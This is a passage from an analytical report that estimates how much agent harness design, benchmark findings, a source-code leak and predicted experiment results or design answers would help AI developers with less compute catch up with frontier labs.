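5. The harness adds the result to the record. If the record has grown too long, it deletes or summarises part of it.
6. The harness may check the work, for example by running the library's tests, and then continues, retries or stops.

The designer of an agent's harness, the software built around the model, makes choices at every point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that the model retains no information from one step to the next except what the harness puts in its prompt.

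*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of choices that went wrong. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, made 69 calls to tools that a harness called Goose didn't have, nearly all to read files. Other models used Goose's command line instead. In another harness, Nanobot, the software that shortens the record sometimes removed a tool's result before the model had seen it. In a third harness, the agent overlooked a valid document and then carefully checked the files it had collected, but the check couldn't reveal that one was missing.

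Small errors matter more in long tasks. Say a task takes 50 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of success is 0.98^50, or 36%. A check that catches and repairs half of the errors raises it to 0.99^50, or 61%. A better model that makes half as many errors would also reach 61% without the check, and 78% with it.

### A better memory for the same model

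The clearest example of a harness making a difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

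OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that aren't public. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

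| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the better harness scores much higher at every level. It also costs less, because the model doesn't repeat its earlier thinking. A group with little compute could use this idea immediately. But OpenAI already used both harness settings in its own products and offered them to customers, so a predictor that recommended them would have added little.

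The developer of another harness, Strands Agents, claims a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. An independent test might not confirm the developer's result.

The model made at least as much difference as the harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, 55 points more than Sol's original score, and the better harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points.

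### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

Some designs improve results by using more compute. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system from three existing models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce up to 29 solutions for each puzzle. Eight come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at them as pictures and 11 from writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the solutions. Each reads all of them, along with the reasoning behind them, and ranks its top two. A first choice gets two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two grids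 with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

Judges do better than a majority vote because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. With judges, the system solved seven more of the 167 public test grids than it would have with a vote, and the judges accounted for only 13% of its cost.

In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that Land's system had scored 72.9% on its non-public puzzles at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at $1.90, so the system gained 20 points at about 20 times the cost, though Land suspects that failed requests to the models inflated the bill. At that price, all 120 puzzles cost less than $5,000. Land had built the highest-scoring system on the leaderboard alone, with help from AI tools and without training a model.

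### Varying the model and the harness separately

These results don't show how much of an agent's performance usually comes from its harness. Several studies have tried to find out by running the same models in different harnesses.

Older results on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, suggest that the harness matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Mini-SWE-agent, a very short harness, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5, the latter less than a point behind a much more elaborate harness. But high scores also leave less room for harnesses to differ.

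In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts and found that the harness can still matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of one set of software tasks with a specialised harness and 34% with a general-purpose one.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later version of these data, along with a second collection, to ask whether a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks and harnesses. They define its reliability as

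V / (V + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h)),

where V is the variation between models that persists everywhere, T is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, H is how much it changes from harness to harness, and R is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. More tasks shrink only T/t and R/(t × h). They leave H/h unchanged, so they can't make up for testing in too few harnesses.

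Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone, but from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents (a model plus its harness). On some benchmarks, then, a model's rank is weak evidence of how it would do in another harness. The estimates for models are rough because most of the original benchmarks had only two harnesses.

In a small controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses and tested each model twice on 100 software tasks. The simplest harness had no retries or checks, and the most complete could detect repeated actions and return to an earlier state. Switching from the worst harness to the best raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed them by 2.5 to 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

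That ratio is partly due to the choice of models, which were close together on a public leaderboard. The experiment is good evidence that a group with a near-frontier model can gain more from a better harness than from switching to a similar model, but it doesn't show that a good harness can replace a much better model.

Yao and colleagues covered a wider range, testing ten models and seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Agents earned partial credit for incomplete work.

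| Model | Score in its best harness | Score in its worst harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.6 | 52.2 |

A poor pairing of model and harness can score very badly, as Qwen did in Goose. But among the five harnesses with the best overall scores, switching harnesses typically changed a model's score by about four points, while the best and worst models in each of those harnesses were 11 to 15 points apart. So once a group has a competent harness, the choice of model matters more.

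Choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of one good harness for all of them, changed the average score by at most 0.14 points on tasks held back for testing. The share of tasks completed in full rose more, by about 2.6 percentage points. A rival that already uses a good public harness would therefore get a small gain from advice on which one suits its model.

Advice that works for one model can also fail for another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, the harness had a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time.

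### Letting software search for the design

A group that doesn't know how to design a better harness can also have an AI system look for one. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code running Opus 4.6 for this. Claude Code reads the code, scores and complete logs of every harness tried so far, works out why they failed and writes new ones. Another program tests these and saves the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

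On a text-classification problem, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read full logs and 34.6% when it could read only code and scores. A predictor that explains why a design fails might therefore help more than one that only ranks designs.

Lee and colleagues also tested their harness on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks at a computer's command line. With Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two open harnesses the search started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. These gains are modest and may be overstated, because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test.

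Even so, the method limits the value of a leaked answer about harness design. If all 60 harnesses attempted every task once, at an assumed $1 per attempt, the search would cost about $5,300. An answer that let a rival skip this search would save it a few thousand dollars and perhaps a day. The answer would be worth more for work that nobody can score automatically, because the search needs scores to compare designs.

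*ADIAS* (2026) describes a method that searches more widely, DGM-Hyperagents, which can rewrite both the agent and the procedure for improving it. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) adapts harnesses so that cheaper models can do the work. According to its title, the resulting agents cost 90% less.

### The leak of Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Anthropic confirmed the leak to the press and blamed a packaging mistake, according to TechSpot. The leak gave rivals a complete commercial harness. Its roughly 512,000 lines covered the command-line tool and the software that directs the model's work, and included references to unreleased features. *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times by the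 time Anthropic removed it.

No public measurement shows that rivals gained from the leak, which VentureBeat (2026) called a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Judging by the available tests, they had little to gain. When Lee and colleagues compared ten harnesses running Opus 4.6 that same month, Claude Code came last, with 58.0%. In later tests by Yao and colleagues, it was about level with several open-source harnesses. Competitors may have borrowed useful parts without saying so, and Claude Code may have strengths that these tests don't measure. Still, the leak exposed half a million lines of working code, far more than a predictor's answer would contain, and had no visible effect on who could build good agents.

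### How long an advantage lasts

A new model can overtake an elaborate harness within months. Land submitted his system in December 2025. By the time he wrote it up, newer models had narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost, and he expected the advantage of systems like his over their best single model to shrink as models improved.

With improved memory, Sol scored 38.3% in July 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% without that improvement, on games that seem harder, since Sol had done worse on them than on the public ones. Astra also gained from the improved memory, so the idea was still useful.

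Ideas that give a model information it would otherwise lose will probably last longer than ones that compensate for a particular weakness. In a 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, one winning entry had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off (ARC Prize, 2026). But Zhang and colleagues don't expect better models to make harnesses unnecessary, and note that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved.

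A group can move a good harness to a newer model as soon as it has access to that model. A group that depends on open-weight models may have to wait about six months for one that matches today's frontier.

### The ceiling set by the model

On the long tasks in TerminalBench-2, the best harness that Lee and colleagues listed got the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, to 37.6%, about 20 points below the 58.0% that Opus 4.6 reached in its worst harness. Land's system also reached a limit on one puzzle, where all 29 attempts were wrong and the judges couldn't find a correct answer either.

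The limit is less clear for everyday work. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the small Qwen model never matched Sol's average score. But with each model in its best harness, Qwen met every requirement in 33% of tasks and Sol in 32%. That difference is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers ran each combination of model and harness only once. The similar results do suggest that many of these tasks depend on keeping track of requirements, which a harness can help with, rather than on solving problems beyond the smaller model's ability.

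## What a design answer would add for each kind of rival

A better harness is cheap to adopt, but the underlying model limits how far it can take a small group. Ideas about training can raise that limit if the rival has the chips, data and engineers to use them. The value of an answer also depends on what it contains. It could be any of these:

- Confirmation that a direction works, such as a high probability for the statement that agents keep improving with practice on much longer tasks.
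- A ranking of candidate experiments, for a developer with more ideas than it can test.
- A full recipe, with the architecture, settings, data mixture and training stages in enough detail for good engineers to follow.
- A new training principle, meaning a general method that opens up a new way of improving models, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did.

A predictor that only gives probabilities could directly confirm a direction or rank experiments. Getting a recipe from it would take many more questions, and somebody would have to think of a new principle before the predictor could assess it.

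### Why confirmation can matter

Confirmation adds no new method, but it can be worth a lot to a developer that can't afford a mistake. Suppose a compute-poor laboratory thinks a design has a one-in-five chance of doubling its efficiency, and a proper test would take a quarter of its compute for the year. If the design works, the laboratory can use the remaining 0.75 of its compute at double efficiency, which gives 1.5. If it fails, the laboratory is left with 0.75. The average is

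0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.9,

which is less than the 1 it would have without the test. A laboratory that looks only one year ahead would therefore skip the test and never learn that the design works. With a confirmation it trusts, it can adopt the design immediately and reach 2.

For a company with ten times the compute, the same test takes only 2.5% of the budget. Without a confirmation, the company would run the test itself and, if the design works, still have 97.5% of the compute it would have had with one. So confirmation helps the laboratory with less compute much more.

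Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a historical example in "Lock Down the Labs", a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction, and he reluctantly kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. A single number from Fermi could have corrected the mistake, but the Germans had no published result to check Bothe's against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed their project, though he may overstate the effect, since the project had other problems too.

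### What a gap is worth in months

A simple formula converts a gap in effective compute into time:

months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(g),

where g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. For illustration, take 15-fold growth. A rival with a 20-fold gap is then about 13 months behind. An answer that doubles its efficiency cuts the gap to tenfold and the delay to about ten months, which saves three.

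| Yearly growth | Basis | 20-fold gap | 10-fold gap | Saved by doubling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Assumed slowdown | 22 months | 17 months | 5.2 months |
| 10-fold | Aschenbrenner's trend | 16 months | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 15-fold | Illustration | 13 months | 10 months | 3.1 months |
| 24-fold | Sixfold efficiency, fourfold compute | 11 months | 9 months | 2.6 months |
| 64-fold | 16-fold efficiency, fourfold compute | 9 months | 7 months | 2.0 months |

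The tenfold rate comes from Aschenbrenner's estimate that compute and algorithmic efficiency each add half an order of magnitude a year, as summarised in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). Aschenbrenner expects further gains from methods such as reinforcement learning. The last row uses Scher's median rate for catch-up, which may be too high for the frontier.

Doubling efficiency saves the same number of months whatever the initial gap, because the formula depends on the logarithm. This saving is an upper limit. If the rival would have found the idea anyway before it had the compute to build a particular agent, the leak doesn't bring that agent forward.

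By most tests, the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that lag equals a gap of about 2.5- to 5-fold, much smaller than the tenfold gap in compute facing a compute-poor laboratory. Effective compute would have to grow 100-fold a year for a tenfold gap to produce a six-month lag.

Copying the leader's methods can explain only part of the mismatch. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 2.6 times the leader's efficiency to be only six months behind, given 15-fold annual growth. Distillation could supply that if Epoch AI is right that it narrows the gap several-fold. The benchmarks may also overstate followers' performance, and CAISI estimates that V4-Pro is eight months behind, a longer lag that implies a sixfold gap.

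The compute gap behind these models may also be smaller than tenfold. The comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu covers all their spending on compute, but the lag depends on the compute used for particular models. According to Epoch AI, the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically, and the best models aren't always the ones that took the most compute.

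Or the formula may be wrong, because it assumes that a laboratory has one level of efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a wide spread in efficiency between models from the same developer, so a follower's best model may do much better than its average compute and methods would suggest. They also saw weak signs that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, though the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

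How much an answer would help depends on which explanation is right. If followers keep up by copying ideas quickly, they would soon have had the answer anyway. If they depend on distillation, their own methods may be weaker than one would guess from their models, and a good recipe could help them more. If effective compute grows 100-fold a year, an answer that doubles efficiency saves less than two months.

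### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Laboratories use compute to run experiments and learn what works. A tool that could predict the results would give them that knowledge without the chips needed to run the experiments. This is the best reason to think that design answers could make up for a shortage of compute, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models can predict such results.

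In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and described each method without its results. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs to predict which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It predicted correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

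Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and reasoning models such as o3 did little better. These results are better than they look, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 64% right, while a majority vote of five specialists got 49%. The best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 60%, only two pairs fewer than the system. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that researchers had put into practice, and it got 64% right. These comparisons are the closest match to what a laboratory needs, but coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 12.

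Pairwise accuracy gives a rough idea of how many tests a ranking saves. Suppose one of n ideas works, and the ranking places it above any given bad idea with probability p. A laboratory that tests the ideas in order then needs an average of

1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)

tests to find the good one. With ten ideas, that is 5.5 tests in random order, 4.3 at 64% accuracy and 3.1 at 77%. The laboratory's experiments would therefore go about 1.3 to 1.8 times as far.

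*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained other models to compare ideas and tested them partly on a private test set from Wen and colleagues. The newest models can make useful predictions without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI systems propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning contests. Five models then predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results.

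Bansal and colleagues estimate that a laboratory testing only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the figures were 42% and 36%. A real list of ideas would probably be harder to rank, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes on theirs to make the score worse. They conclude that predictions can help a laboratory choose which experiments to run but can't yet replace them.

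A rival with access to Opus 5.5 can therefore already get fairly good rankings. A leaked ranking from the predictor would help it only to the extent that the predictor ranks better than Opus 5.5. A laboratory that had to rely on open-weight models would gain more from the leak.

### Experience improves the predictions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that records of past experiments improve predictions of new results more than a better model does. They collected 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 chip-hours and asked language models to predict the results of new ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the results. In five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

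Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one of these settings. The weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less than records did. Records from other settings helped less than records from the same setting, but still roughly halved the loss from failing to choose the best experiment.

A laboratory with a large archive of experiments could therefore make better predictions than a rival using the same model. Wang and colleagues warn that prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with such archives, and the leaders have probably run far more experiments than laboratories with little compute. But the archive in their study was cheap by the standards of frontier development, at about $344,000 if a chip-hour costs $2, and most of the models in it were tiny.

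An answer that is right for one developer can also be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues describe a change to an optimiser, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. But the existing recipe in this setting already used that type of optimiser, and the change made the model worse. A rival that steals a ranking made for the leader's recipe could run into the same problem.

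Better predictions have so far brought only modest gains in a complete research agent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used predictions to choose which of an agent's proposed solutions to run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

### How much compute good judgement can replace

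*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute research judgement is worth. The study gave AI models and 24 human experts eight small research problems, such as choosing training data. The participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. A model that reached the best expert's score with half the compute had a multiplier of 2.

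Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a leaked ranking will soon be out of date, because rivals will be able to get better advice from ordinary models.

The multiplier can be used to estimate how much compute better judgement could free for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 90% of its compute on research and 10% on final runs in 2024. If a laboratory with that split made its experiments 2.3 times as productive, it could do the same research with 39% of its compute. That would leave 61% for final runs, about six times as much as before. At 15-fold annual growth, a sixfold increase takes about eight months.

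The actual gain would probably be much smaller. Bigger models may need bigger experiments, and some research compute is used to produce synthetic data, which predictions don't replace. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave participants a clear score to improve. When they hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by about half, though that result wasn't statistically significant. Their multiplier also measures time saved on a single chip, so a laboratory that normally runs many experiments side by side might save less.

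A rival with only a leaked answer benefits even less, because the answer replaces experiments on just one question. To save compute on every later question, the rival would need the predictor itself or one like it.

### Secrets worth ten to a hundred times the compute

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a leading laboratory's algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to a rival as 10 to 100 times more compute. The leading companies have stopped publishing their best methods, so their advances should build up into a large private advantage. He estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, and that leaked methods could easily cancel that out.

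His figure covers all the secrets a company accumulates, which is far more than one design answer. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage would take two years of algorithmic progress and a 100-fold advantage would take four. The estimate therefore assumes that rivals don't learn or rediscover these methods for years.

So far, rivals have caught up much faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview, and the best open-weight models are now about half a year behind. Leaks and independent discovery would both produce a short lag, so this doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who predicted that poor security would let the secrets leak. DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 appeared, so at least part of its success came from its own research.

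Aschenbrenner also says that a short conversation could convey many key secrets. He compares them to the methods of trading firms, whose employees told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their advantage. Bansal and colleagues provide some support for this. They had two AI systems carry out the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same result for 58. Ideas with exact settings worked equally well whichever system carried them out, while vague ones sometimes led to different experiments. But these were small jobs that took minutes, and they don't test the skill needed to keep a large training run stable.

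His case is strongest when the design idea is a new principle. He expected the next big advances to come from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because companies would run short of human-written text. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models then brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. At 15-fold growth a year, a rival without an idea of that size would be ten months behind a leader with the same compute.

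### Where the objections fail

A design answer would let a compute-rich company catch up completely if it has as many chips as the leader and lacks only the idea. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth if both used the answer. But the leader might not be willing to use it. Researchers looking for safe agents might discover a design that is powerful but unsafe. A cautious leader wouldn't build it, and a rival that did could overtake the leader.

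The cost of the final training run is a serious obstacle for a laboratory that has a recipe for a large new model but little compute. A company with plenty of compute can pay for the run and would lose only the months that training takes. A new principle could be much cheaper to use if it can be applied by further training an existing model. By DeepSeek's count, turning V3 into R1 took only $294,000 of chip time. V3 was free to download, so a well-funded small group could have paid for the same training if it had known the method. It would still have needed capable engineers, problems to train the model on and money for failed attempts.

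Rivals also have to check the answer, since a leaked document doesn't come with the predictor's track record. Checking an idea that improves efficiency by 20% could take many experiments, because ordinary variation between training runs can hide such a small gain. A new principle has no working example to reassure the rival, but a large effect, such as R1-Zero's gain in mathematics, is easy to tell from noise. However, a laboratory with little compute might not be able to properly test an idea that works only at large scale, though a company with plenty could.

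Finally, ideas spread anyway. This makes answers about improvements to public methods much less valuable, because rivals may be only months from finding those improvements themselves. The objection is much weaker for a new principle that no one has used, because rivals could take years to find it. A compute-rich company could use all that time to train and run agents at scale.

### Each answer with each rival

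The table combines these arguments. Its figures in months assume 15-fold yearly growth and a rival that already has suitable data and engineers but wouldn't otherwise have found the idea in time.

| Answer | Compute-rich company with weaker methods | Compute-poor laboratory | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that a direction works | Little, because it can afford the test | Up to 3 months if the design doubles efficiency and the laboratory wouldn't have risked testing it | Little, because it can test harness ideas cheaply and can't train a large model |
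| Ranking of experiments | Some time saved on tests too big to run side by side | Experiments go perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times as far | A few thousand dollars saved on harness design, or more where software can't score the work |
| Full recipe | About 6 months if it quadruples efficiency, because the chips are already there | About 3 months if it doubles efficiency, plus saved experiments | Little, unless it covers further training of an open-weight model |
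| New training principle worth tenfold to a leader | About 10 months, enough to catch or pass a leader that doesn't use it | About 10 months, or 6 if the idea works better at scale | Possibly a large gain if it works on an open-weight model, otherwise none until someone releases a model that uses it |

The six-month figure for a compute-poor laboratory is based on the assumption that an idea yielding a tenfold gain for the leader yields only a fourfold gain with a tenth of the compute, as with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

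New design principles would bring the largest gains, but they are also the kind of answer that AI systems have shown the least ability to produce. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI researchers submitted in their study. Most used known recipes or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. A predictor could still recognise a new principle that a person proposed. But if predictors resemble today's models, most of their useful answers will confirm or rank designs, which would help laboratories with little compute the most.
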